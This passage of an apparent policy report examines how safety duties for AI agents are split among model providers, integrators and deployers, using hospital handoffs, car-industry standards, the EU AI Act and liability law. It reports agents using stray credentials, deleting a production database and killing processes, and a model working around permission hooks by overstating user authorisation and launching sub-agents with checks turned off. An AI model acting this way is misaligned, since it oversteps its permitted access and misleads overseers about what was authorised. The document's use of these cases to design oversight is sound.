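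For suggested instructions, an integrator has to turn to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers. As of November 2026, it includes a warning that Opus 4.6 may delete files or take other actions that are hard to reverse, and a paragraph integrators can copy that tells the model to ask first. A stricter paragraph further down, for agents that handle payments, overrides the first. An integrator that copied only the first would have an agent that sends money once a person says yes, whereas Anthropic now recommends that by default the agent prepare the payment and leave a person to release it. Anthropic also points out that even good advice and well-written prompts don't enforce anything, so a person should approve each use of a tool that can move money.

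Integrators often pass the decisions on again in their guides. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, such as Salesforce's, generally offer optional safeguards and publish little about the built-in ones. Nine of the 30 agents they studied let the customer choose among models from different providers. The integrator can't describe the model's weaknesses in its guide if it doesn't know which model the customer will pick.

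### Two sets of documents checked against I-PASS

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, on 1 September 2026. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor wrote its documents as a handoff, so comparing the card and Cursor's safety pages with the five elements of I-PASS is a little unfair. But a company that builds on Claude or uses Cursor may have little else to go on.

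| I-PASS element | Anthropic's system card | Cursor's safety pages |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Partly. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", but this isn't a rating for everyday accidents | Partly. Cursor warns that nothing separates an agent from the user's own account, but doesn't say which models need closer watching |
| Patient summary | Yes, in more than 200 pages | Yes: what agents can read, change and run |
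| Action list | No section on tasks for integrators | Partly. Cursor recommends several controls, without an owner or a deadline for any of them |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | Partly. Anthropic describes rare failures, but its summary has no plan for an integrator that sees one | Partly. Cursor explains how to block commands and undo changes to code, but not how to recover a deleted database |
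| Synthesis by the receiver | No | No |

Cursor recommends "hooks", small programs that check an agent's action before it happens, and presents them as a barrier that works whatever the model suggests. But Anthropic reports that, in internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it also launched other agents with the permission checks turned off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. If that rate carried over, an integrator whose agents produced a million responses a day could see dozens of cases daily.

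Anthropic's hooks are different from Cursor's, so this doesn't show that Cursor's would fail, but it does suggest that someone should find out whether a crashed Cursor hook blocks the agent's command or lets it through. A doctor would put that task on the action list and name the person responsible. In these documents, nobody is assigned the task, because a reader has to combine two companies' pages to see that it exists.

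Neither company makes it easy to find out who is responsible for such a question. Anthropic's introduction to the card directs all enquiries to its general support page. Cursor does better on security. It gives an email address for reporting vulnerabilities, promises to acknowledge reports within five business days, and says it will email all users about critical incidents. A supplier can't know who should do a task at each customer's company, but it could leave a blank for the name and withhold live access until the customer fills it in.

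The receiver's confirmation is missing altogether. Clicking to accept a setting doesn't show that the person understood it. In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a post on Cursor's forum, a customer complained that they hadn't realised the agent could reach every file on the computer. They had also expected a list of allowed commands to block all others, which it didn't do in the mode they had chosen. This is a single complaint, and the customer had opened the computer's top-level folder as the workspace. But asking the customer "What can this agent reach, and what will your list block?" would have exposed both mistakes.

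A careful reader could make a similar mistake today. One Cursor page first says that every terminal command requires approval by default, then describes a newer default that lets some commands run without asking. Someone who stopped reading after the first statement would believe that a person sees every command.

### A one-page handoff for a coding agent

The example handoff below is untested and isn't any company's actual form. It is for a coding agent that can affect live systems, and it assumes that the model provider, integrator, deployer and cloud host are separate. The failure modes come from Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6. In one internal case, the model shut down all of a user's processes because one appeared to be broken.

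| Line | Entry | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Watcher: the agent can change live systems | Integrator sets it; deployer can raise it |
| Known failure modes | If a login fails, the model may look for other credentials and use them. It may stop or delete more than the task requires | Provider adds new ones within two working days |
| Tested configurations | Model and scaffold versions; staging only; approvals on. Not tested: live credentials within reach, or approvals off | Integrator |
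| Credentials and deletions | Every credential the agent can read, what each can delete, and how long each kind of deletion can be undone | Deployer's head of engineering, before launch, with written answers from the cloud host |
| Actions that need approval | Deleting data or backups, changing permissions, or using a credential not issued for the task | Integrator blocks them outside the model; deployer's engineer on duty approves |
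| Monitoring | A log of commands, with an alert for each item in the line above | Integrator keeps the log; engineer on duty answers alerts |
| Stopping and recovery | Cancel the agent's credentials, phone the cloud host's emergency contact, restore from a copy held elsewhere | Engineer on duty, after one practice run |
| Fresh handoff | A new model, default setting, tool or credential; a move from staging to live; any accident | Whoever makes the change tells the others first |
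| Confirmation | In the deployer's own words: what the agent could destroy, and what would stop it. Then one attempted deletion on a test copy | Integrator checks the answer before enabling live access |

The line on credentials and deletions would have been the most useful one in the PocketOS accident. PocketOS would have had to find the stray token, learn that it gave access to the whole account, and ask Railway how long a deletion could be undone. If Railway had answered carefully, PocketOS would have learned that the 48-hour delay applied to Railway's website but not its API. The emergency contact would also have shortened the outage, because PocketOS would have reached Railway sooner.

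The approval line might have stopped the deletion, but only if Cursor had enforced it outside the model. PocketOS already had written rules telling the agent to be careful, and they didn't prevent the deletion. Monitoring wouldn't have prevented it either, because nine seconds was too short for someone to read an alert and cancel the credential. The list of failure modes would have helped only indirectly, by giving PocketOS a reason to search its files.

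A form is easy to design around a past accident, but it may not cover the next one. It could also become too long to be useful, like the template that the hospitalists in Atlanta abandoned. A company should probably reserve the form for agents that can destroy something, and use much less paperwork for an agent that drafts emails.

### Has anyone tried it?

Several researchers proposed structured handoffs for AI in 2025 and 2026, but mostly for use within a task rather than between companies. An agent gets stuck and passes the task to a person, or one agent passes work to another. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), for example, proposes a second agent that watches the first for signs of failure. When the second agent hands over to a person, it sends the conversation, any partial results and a summary of what the first agent was trying to do.

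*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a handoff package containing the original goal in its exact words, the progress so far, the reason for stopping, the saved state of the work and a suggested next step. The package covers much of the same information as the first four elements of I-PASS. It has no equivalent of the fifth, so the agent has no way to check whether the person has understood.

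Commercial products have the same omission. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looks at how Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce hand conversations to human staff. All three can pass on the history or a summary, but their documentation doesn't indicate that any of them checks what the human has understood.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is closer to the case of several companies because it covers agents working across organisational boundaries. In its example, a chatbot requests travel for an employee who needs flights to Sydney "next week" and a hotel near the venue. A second agent would have to guess the dates. If the request is a form with fields for the departure airport and date, the missing details are obvious. The paper also recommends logging both the message each agent received and what the agent inferred from it. That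 log would be a kind of repeat-back, but it could prevent mistakes only if someone read it before the agent acted.

A standard file could supply some of the template's lines automatically. *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes one that describes an agent's goal, instructions, tools and preferred models. Software could compare two versions of such a file and trigger a new handoff when the model changed, but it couldn't check whether anyone at the deployer understood the change.

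No published trial appears to have tested whether structured handoffs between a model provider, an integrator and a deployer reduce accidents, and there isn't good evidence on whether companies would even fill in the forms. The quality of a handoff is hard to measure in any field. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) points out that hospitals have mostly judged their protocols by counting medical errors afterwards, because they lacked a reliable way to measure the handoff itself. AI companies would need something like the nine-hospital study of I-PASS, but they have no shared definition of an error and nobody equivalent to a research nurse to review their logs. For now, the case for structured handoffs between AI companies rests on how similar their situation is to a hospital's.

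### Where the comparison fails

When a doctor hands over her patients and goes home, somebody else is responsible for them for the night. A model provider, by contrast, still controls the model after the integrator has built an agent on it, and the integrator still controls the scaffold after the deployer has switched the agent on. All three have duties at the same time.

Because of this overlap, a handoff document should do more than transfer information. Otherwise, a provider could claim that disclosing a failure mode ended its duty and made any accident the customer's problem. The template has a column for owners partly for this reason. The overlap also has an advantage over the hospital handoff, because the provider remains available to answer questions months later or repair the fault for everyone.

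A more obvious difference is that the day doctor talks to one colleague, while a large provider may have thousands of integrators. Spending half an hour with each of 10,000 integrators would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year, which a large provider could afford. But it would have to repeat these conversations with each important release, and Anthropic's developer guide already covers 16 current models.

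A provider could replace most of these conversations with a test. It could supply a practice environment in which a login fails and a nearby file contains a powerful credential, and ask integrators to run their finished agents there before using a new model. This is better than a repeat-back in one respect, because an integrator can describe a risk perfectly and still build an agent that mishandles it. The provider could then talk only with integrators whose agents failed or could do unusual damage. However, integrators might train or instruct their agents to pass that particular test.

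The two doctors also work for the same hospital and want the same thing for the patient. Anthropic supplies Cursor with models and competes with it through Claude Code, so it has a commercial reason to keep its best safeguards to itself. It may also worry that a detailed list of failures would help attackers. The deployer receiving the handoff has a reason to hold back too, because signing a statement that it understands the risks creates evidence against it. Its lawyers may prefer that it sign nothing. Such fears exist in hospitals, but doctors don't usually consult a lawyer before repeating back what they were told in a handoff.

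A handoff is still possible despite these conflicts. A provider can warn that its model uses stray credentials without revealing how it trained the model, as Anthropic did. But companies are likely to be vague on any line of the form that could expose a secret or weaken their legal position, so a voluntary form would probably work best for uncontroversial details such as version numbers and emergency contacts.

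Finally, a model provider can replace the model an agent runs on with a different one, whereas a hospital patient may get worse overnight but is still the same patient. In its guide, Anthropic tells developers that asking Claude to check its own work reliably catches errors, but that they should remove this instruction for Opus 5 because it leads to excessive checking. It also tells them to retest advice measured on one model before applying it to another. Anthropic has also written that the assumptions in scaffolds "grow stale as Claude gets more capable".

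A handoff between AI companies is valid only for the versions named in it. If the deployer can change models from a menu, it can make the document out of date with one click. The integrator could require a new confirmation before an agent with live access runs on the new model, but this would annoy customers who want to try the latest release immediately.

### A closer comparison: parts for cars

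Carmakers divide labour in a similar way. They buy steering, brakes and software from suppliers, and everyone involved keeps some responsibility for safety. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has rules for dividing the safety work among them.

When a carmaker and a supplier develop a safety-related system together, the standard calls for a development interface agreement. Each side names a safety manager. The agreement divides the safety activities between them and lists the information and documents they must exchange.

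Suppose a supplier is developing the controller for a car's power steering. The carmaker works out that an unexpected turn of the wheel at motorway speed could kill someone, and sets a limit on how quickly the controller must detect a fault. The supplier designs the controller to meet the limit and tests it. The carmaker then tests it in the car. If the supplier finds that the limit can't be met, it knows whom to tell.

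This fits an AI agent better than a change of shift does, because the companies hold their duties at the same time and agree on them before anything goes wrong. For a banking agent, Salesforce and a large bank could agree that Salesforce tests each new model on the bank's most common tasks, the bank checks what every credential allows, and neither enables a new tool until both have finished. But the two companies have to negotiate such an agreement, and PocketOS was in no position to negotiate safety tasks with Anthropic.

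The carmakers' rules for parts made without a particular vehicle in mind are more relevant to small customers. A chip maker may design a microcontroller that will end up in dozens of different cars. The standard calls such a part a safety element out of context. The chip maker writes down its assumptions about how others will use the chip, for example that a separate circuit will cut the power if the chip stops responding. A company that puts the chip in a car has to check that those assumptions hold. If the car has no such circuit, somebody must change the car's design or the chip, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

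A general-purpose model is also made for customers its provider has never met. The provider could publish assumptions such as "the agent can't read credentials it doesn't need" and "something outside the model blocks deletions until a person approves". The closest item in the EU's documentation form is the description of systems the model is suitable for. But an entry such as "coding assistants" only names a kind of system, so it doesn't give the integrator a specific condition to check, as an assumption about credentials would.

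The integrator couldn't check all of the assumptions itself. Cursor can't know which keys its customers have left in their files, so it would have to pass that assumption on to PocketOS as a condition of giving the agent live access. Each company would confirm the assumptions it can check and pass on the rest. The last company would receive a short list of assumptions that nobody else had verified, which would be much more useful to it than a 200-page system card.

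The comparison with cars has limits too. A chip maker can specify what its chip should do and test whether it does, but a provider can't specify everything a general-purpose model should do, and a promise that the model will never use a stray credential couldn't be relied on. ISO 26262 also mainly covers malfunctions, and nothing has malfunctioned when an agent uses a credential it has found to finish its task. Many agent accidents are closer to the hazards covered by ISO 21448, a separate automotive standard for systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation.

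Cars also change slowly. A supplier can't replace the chips in a million vehicles overnight, so the carmaker has time to check the new version. To give integrators the same time, a provider would have to keep the old model available while they tested the new one. Carmakers adopted these rules as good engineering practice, and there seems to be no study comparing accidents in cars developed with and without an interface agreement. So although cars are a closer comparison than hospitals, the evidence from them is no better.

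## Which safety duties do law and contracts assign to whom?

European law has a counterpart to the carmakers' interface agreement. The EU's AI Act will require a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with its own suppliers on the information, technical access and other help they will give it. But whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. The category includes hiring and credit scoring but leaves out most of what agents do. The EU has postponed the requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

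### One agent under the AI Act

Suppose an integrator builds an office assistant on another company's model and sells it under its own name. A hotel chain uses the assistant to book travel for its staff, and later to rank job applicants.

The model provider has the same duties whatever the hotel chain does. Article 53 of the Act requires it to keep technical documentation for regulators, tell integrators what the model can and can't do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has "systemic risk", which roughly means it is one of the most advanced, Article 55 also requires the provider to test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that these duties began in August 2025, but that regulators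 didn't start enforcing the Act more widely until 2 August 2026, and that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that its safety chapter requires tests of the model with tools and scaffolding, so a provider that signs it has to test something like an agent, though not the integrator's agent. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must look for other risks too, but only those large enough to affect the EU market or society, which would rarely include a hotel chain's unfair ranking of job applicants.

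The code also requires each signatory to assign four jobs inside the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The signatory must give the people who do these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The model provider, the integrator and the hotel chain don't have to agree on a similar list among themselves, although duties are more easily missed between companies than inside one.

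As long as the assistant only books travel, the integrator's main duty under the Act is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. This rule, Article 50, has applied since August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to follow it. Early readings of the guidelines suggest that an agent acting for somebody should also disclose whom it represents, according to *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung* on the German legal blog Digitalisierung & Recht. The integrator and the hotel chain must each help their staff understand AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

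Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, which brings much heavier duties. The integrator has to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records, write instructions, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and secure. The hotel chain, as the deployer, has its own duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also report risks and incidents to the system's provider and the authorities, and tell workers and applicants about the system.

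The table applies the Act to the eight safety duties introduced at the start, assuming that the integrator is the system's provider.

| Safety duty | Agent that isn't high-risk | High-risk agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the whole agent | Nobody | Integrator |
| Limiting access | Nobody | Integrator, as part of security |
| Confirming irreversible actions | Nobody | Integrator makes oversight possible; deployer supplies the people |
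| Monitoring | Nobody | Deployer; integrator also collects information from its customers |
| Passing on warnings | Model provider informs integrator | Integrator and deployer also inform each other; suppliers help under a written agreement |
| Stopping the agent | Nobody | Integrator builds in a way to stop it; deployer suspends use if it sees a serious risk |
| Repairing the fault | Nobody | Integrator |
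| Reporting accidents | Provider of a systemic-risk model reports serious incidents | Integrator and deployer also report |

"Nobody" here means nobody under the AI Act. Other laws fill some of the gaps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that most kinds of agent handle personal data, so the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, nearly always applies as well. If PocketOS had served European rental businesses, the GDPR would have required it to be able to restore their customers' data promptly after an accident and to tell the businesses about the loss without undue delay. European law therefore assigns a duty to keep usable backups of personal data, whatever software deleted the original.

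### What the EU postponed

The duties in the right-hand column were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed most of them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, lawmakers did so because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed duties, which include Article 26 and the rule on written agreements, now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

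Some systems will escape for longer. The high-risk rules won't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. If an integrator launches a hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting them. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

If replacing an agent's model counts as a significant change of design, most agents will lose the exemption quickly, because integrators change models often. But an integrator might keep an old model with known faults to avoid the new duties. If replacing the model doesn't count, the exemption could cover an agent that behaves quite differently from the one first sold.

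### When a customer becomes the provider

Whether the integrator or the hotel chain is responsible for the hiring system depends on how the integrator described its product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an assistant sold for almost any purpose as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows managers using the product to sort CVs. In that case, the integrator is the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

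If the integrator has clearly excluded hiring, the hotel chain becomes the provider when it starts ranking applicants. It then has to manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation and assess the system, in addition to its duties as a deployer. Article 25 also makes a company the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

The Omnibus clarified that the original provider must give a new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so the hotel chain would get no help under this rule.

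The exception is defensible because the hotel chain ignored a clear limit and the integrator never agreed to support a hiring system. But the applicants, whom the Act is meant to protect, had no part in that choice. The hotel chain is now responsible for testing the system and may know almost nothing about how it works. The rule probably works best as a deterrent, since a hotel chain that read it carefully would buy a system built for hiring instead.

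Responsibility is harder to assign after a model update. If the model provider replaces the model underneath a high-risk agent and the agent's accuracy falls below the level the integrator declared, this could be a substantial modification, even though neither the integrator nor the hotel chain made it. Read literally, Article 25 could make the model provider the new provider of the whole agent, because it applies to any "other third party" that makes such a change. It would be odd for a company to become the legal provider of thousands of customers' hiring systems by releasing an update. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the matter.

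The Commission uses a different test for companies that modify the model itself. Such a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, as Nannini and colleagues explain. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵. An integrator that only writes instructions and connects tools does no training, and integrators that do train the model rarely come close to a third.

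The computing-power threshold is easy to apply but not binding, and critics consider it both too broad and too narrow. Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A company can weaken a model's refusals with a little further training and stay far below the threshold. The company would then have duties for the finished agent only if the agent was high-risk or had to disclose that it was an AI.

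### The written agreement

Article 25(4) is the Act's most direct link between the companies in a chain. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to specify in writing what help the provider will get, which must be enough for the provider to meet all its obligations. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaking this rule. Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

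In a good agreement for a hiring agent, the model provider might promise 30 days' notice of updates and access to the new version for testing, and the cloud host might promise to keep the logs and explain how to restore them. The Act doesn't specify such terms. The EU's AI Office can publish template contract terms, but Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that these are voluntary. A large model provider could therefore offer every integrator the same short document, and a small integrator would have little choice but to sign it.

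The rule also fits some suppliers badly. It exempts free and open-source tools, but not free general-purpose models. An integrator that downloads such a model may have had no contact with its maker, so it's unclear who would sign the agreement or whether the licence would be enough. As Neumann and Singh pointed out, an agent may also choose an outside service mid-task. That leaves no time to negotiate a contract, so the integrator would have to restrict the agent to suppliers it already has agreements with, which might be a useful side effect of the rule.

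This agreement is almost the only duty the Act gives tool and infrastructure suppliers, and it is required only if the agent is high-risk. The Act places no general obligation on a payment company or cloud host to delay dangerous commands, recognise an agent or provide an emergency contact.

### Does the Act already cover agents?

The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model, which has its own rules, and that the agent as a whole is an AI system. The law firm Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* describes the same position, that agents need no separate category because the Act applies to every AI system, whatever its design. Nannini and colleagues agree about the definitions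 and consider the absence of a special category deliberate, since a law written around the agents of 2024 would already be out of date.

A defender of the Act can also argue that its light duties for ordinary agents are deliberate. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so it sets stricter requirements for a system that could wrongly deny somebody a job than for one that could book the wrong flight. Companies that worry about their own data can protect it themselves or bargain for protection. The draft guidelines would also close the most obvious loophole by treating broadly advertised agents as high-risk.

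This argument is persuasive about definitions but weaker about risk, because the categories are based on an agent's purpose, with little regard to what it can do. A program that ranks CVs and can't send an email faces the full set of rules, whereas a coding agent that can erase a company's database generally faces almost none. The PocketOS agent was doing routine software work, which is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even in 2028, the Act wouldn't have required anyone to limit that agent's access or test it in PocketOS's systems. The rental businesses and their customers couldn't bargain for protection either, because they had no contract with Anthropic, Cursor or, as far as is known, Railway.

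The high-risk rules may also fit agents poorly. They require accuracy, which can only be judged if someone can say what the correct answer is. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities can conflict and no single decision is clearly correct. They also argue that the Act treats a system as fixed, with stable risks, although an agent's risks depend on its tools and surroundings.

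Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour shifts over time in ways nobody can trace. Strictly applied, this would keep some agents off the market, so it supports calling the Act demanding as much as calling it deficient. They also expect the cybersecurity standard to address where a system enforces its permissions. Like Singapore's regulator, IMDA, they advise enforcing permissions outside the model.

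A deployer's ability to carry out its duties depends heavily on what others tell it. The hotel chain can follow instructions and watch for strange rankings, but it can't monitor for a weakness it has never heard of. Article 26 requires the chain's overseers to be competent but doesn't give them access to the model provider's test results. Gardhouse and colleagues think that disclosure by providers can't solve the problem of many hands by itself. If they are right, warnings from deployers matter too, but the Act doesn't require them for ordinary agents.

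Supervision also depends on whether the same company makes the model and the agent. When one company or corporate group makes both, the EU's AI Office generally supervises both. When an integrator uses another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the agent, so after an accident each regulator could start with only some of the facts. The Omnibus includes rules on cooperation between them, but those rules have not yet been applied to a serious accident involving a high-risk agent.

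Enforcement against model providers has started. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies changed afterwards. He also describes an open letter in which researchers and campaigners complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently.

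### Britain, Singapore and the United States

Britain mostly regulates the company that carries out an activity, whatever technology it uses. If a bank lets an agent move customers' money, the bank answers to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and its senior managers can be held personally accountable. This leaves little doubt about which company the regulator should hold responsible, and a company in the hotel chain's position can't argue that it only deployed the agent.

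The bank may not know enough or control enough to carry out the duty. Reed and colleagues point out that some risks appear only in combination, and that a supplier may keep other risks confidential or not know about them. The FCA's own Mills Review (2026) on AI in retail finance, which they quote, acknowledges a possible gap in the regulator's ability to "identify a de facto responsible party", even though the system's main advantage is that somebody is always responsible on paper.

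Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible, but want regulators to recognise its suppliers' role. Microsoft, a large supplier of models and cloud services, funded their research. The funding is not an obvious reason to distrust their conclusion, which would increase scrutiny of companies like Microsoft. The British approach is probably adequate for a big bank, which can demand test results from its suppliers and refuse to buy without them, but a small insurance broker has the same kind of responsibility and far less influence over its suppliers.

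Singapore's framework for agents covers more of the chain than the EU's Act does, including advice for tool suppliers. But it is guidance, so ignoring it isn't an offence in itself. A company in Singapore can use it to find out what it should do about a coding agent. The EU's Act would offer very little on a coding agent, though it would impose binding duties for a hiring agent.

The United States has no general federal statute that divides safety duties among the companies behind an agent. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which would cover an integrator that lied about its testing. Some states go further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The act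 is aimed at model providers and catastrophic risks, so an integrator that connects a model to a company's payment system has no comparable duty under it.

American policymakers have also long struggled with software companies that leave their customers to manage the risks. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy on this point. Contracts largely divide the duties where no statute does.

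### What the contracts add

In November 2026, xAI launched Grok Bot, an agent that makes phone calls for its users in the United States. According to Digitalisierung & Recht, which relies on a news report, its terms make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible for the call. The user decides whom to call and why, but the terms also make the user responsible for what the agent says, which xAI and its model largely determine.

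Such a clause couldn't remove xAI's duties under the EU AI Act. A person who uses the agent for private calls isn't a deployer under the Act, so the duties stay with the provider. Companies can agree by contract which of them pays the other, but the contract generally can't release a company from a duty it owes to a regulator. The draft guidelines mention one exception, for a company that puts its name on another company's high-risk system. The two companies can agree to allocate the obligations differently.

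Standard business terms are usually less blunt than xAI's, but they also tend to shift responsibility to the customer. Under OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, OpenAI defended customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, but customers had to cover claims about the applications they had built on its models. With some exceptions, neither side's liability could exceed what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 had a similar structure and also left customers to judge whether the model's output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it.

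Salesforce, an integrator, has also long capped its liability at twelve months of fees in its standard subscription agreement. Under such a cap, a small deployer that pays an integrator 500 a month could recover at most 6,000 for a mistake that cost it 200,000. These contracts also often exclude lost profits, which may be most of the damage.

A cap can also leave the integrator with large losses. Suppose a faulty model update harms all 1,000 of the integrator's customers, and each can claim 6,000. The integrator owes 6 million. If the cap equals the past year's fees and those were 2 million, the integrator can recover at most 2 million from the model provider, even though the provider caused the fault. This weakens the provider's incentive to test updates, unless it fears losing customers. Large buyers can negotiate higher caps and better terms, so the published terms matter most for companies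 like PocketOS.

These clauses deal mainly with who pays. A clause that leaves the customer to judge the output imposes a kind of testing duty, but it provides neither notice of model changes nor guidance on what to look for. Protection against copyright claims doesn't cover a business's losses when its agent deletes its records.

In a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit and colleagues considered a more practical division of duties. They proposed seven practices, including checking that an agent suits its task, requiring approval for some actions, monitoring the agent and making sure it can be shut down. They presented these as a starting point and left open many questions about which company should do what. The AI Act has since made several of these practices mandatory, but only for high-risk systems.

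Cloud companies divide security work with their customers more simply, under a scheme they call shared responsibility. Amazon describes its own part as security "of" the cloud and the customer's as security "in" the cloud. Microsoft publishes a table of tasks, in which Microsoft always looks after the buildings and physical machines and the customer always looks after its data and accounts. Responsibility for the operating system depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to update the system itself, while one that buys finished software doesn't. Microsoft divides responsibility for AI in a similar way, with separate layers for the model platform, the application and the way people use it.

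Such a table is useful because every customer, even one too small to negotiate, can read it before an accident. It also names tasks, which most liability clauses don't. But the supplier writes it and can assign customers tasks they lack the information to do. The table also works best when each task belongs to one layer.

A conventional table for Railway would have made PocketOS responsible for its tokens and Railway for its servers. It would have needed a separate line to cover the delay on deletions, such as "Railway holds every deletion for 48 hours, including deletions through the API." That line would have been true only after Railway added the missing delay.

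## Who pays when an agent causes harm?

If Railway had promised its customers a 48-hour delay before deleting a database and then deleted one immediately, PocketOS could have sued it for breach of contract. But a rental customer whose booking had disappeared could get money from Railway, Cursor or Anthropic only under tort law, the general rules on when someone must compensate another person for a harm.

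Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to control the heating in a block of flats. In a cold week, the agent turns off the heating in a flat that it wrongly identifies as vacant. The pipes burst, and the water ruins paintings and furniture worth 100,000 in the flat below. The model provider had released an update that made the model worse at reading tenancy records. The integrator had not set a minimum temperature in the scaffold, and the property company, the deployer, had ignored two frost warnings.

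### What the victim has to prove

If the tenant downstairs sues for negligence, she must show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of damage. For an experiment with mock jurors, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, simplified the requirements on care, causation and foreseeability into three tests: whether a careful party would have acted differently, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the party could have foreseen it.

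The tenant has to prove negligence separately against each company. Her case against the property company is easy, because it ignored the warnings. To win against the integrator, she probably needs an expert to testify that careful makers of heating software set a minimum temperature. Her case against the provider is the hardest, because only the provider knows how it tested the update, and a court may doubt that a company training a general-purpose model owes a duty of care to a stranger. Causation is less of a problem, since avoiding any one of the three failures would have prevented the flood. But if all three companies took reasonable care, she gets nothing in negligence, however large her loss.

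Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, unless the parties had a contract or some other close relationship. This doesn't affect the tenant, because she lost property, but it might affect a car rental business that sued Anthropic or Cursor over a weekend's lost income.

In a product liability claim, she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she generally doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She could sue the integrator as the maker of the agent and the provider as the maker of a component. A heating agent with no minimum temperature looks defective. It's harder to say whether a model that occasionally misreads a record is defective, because every model does. The property company didn't make the agent, so she would have to sue it in negligence.

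A classic argument for strict liability comes from a 1944 California case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost "among the public as a cost of doing business". Nguyen and colleagues think this reasoning applies to most companies that train or supply AI, but they note that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. American courts have also long disagreed about whether software is a product.

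The tenant might instead argue that somebody should be liable for the agent as an employer is for an employee. Under vicarious liability, employers generally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If this rule applied to AI, the tenant would only need to show that a human caretaker who did the same thing would have been careless, so she wouldn't need anyone's test records.

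However, vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by another person, and the law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person. A court that extended the rule to agents would also have to decide which company was the employer. The property company gave the agent its work, the integrator wrote its standing instructions and the provider trained it. The property company looks most like an employer, but it may not be able to pay.

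### Dividing a loss of 100,000

Suppose the court finds the provider 20% at fault, the integrator 30% and the property company 50%, but the property company is insolvent. Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. The tenant receives 20,000 from the provider and 30,000 from the integrator, and loses the other 50,000.

Under joint and several liability, she can recover the full 100,000 from either solvent company. If she chooses the provider, it can then claim the integrator's 30,000 share from the integrator. The property company's 50,000 share remains. Nguyen and colleagues explain that American rules that reallocate a missing share usually divide it among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The provider and integrator were at fault in a ratio of 20 to 30, so they would bear another 20,000 and 30,000 respectively.

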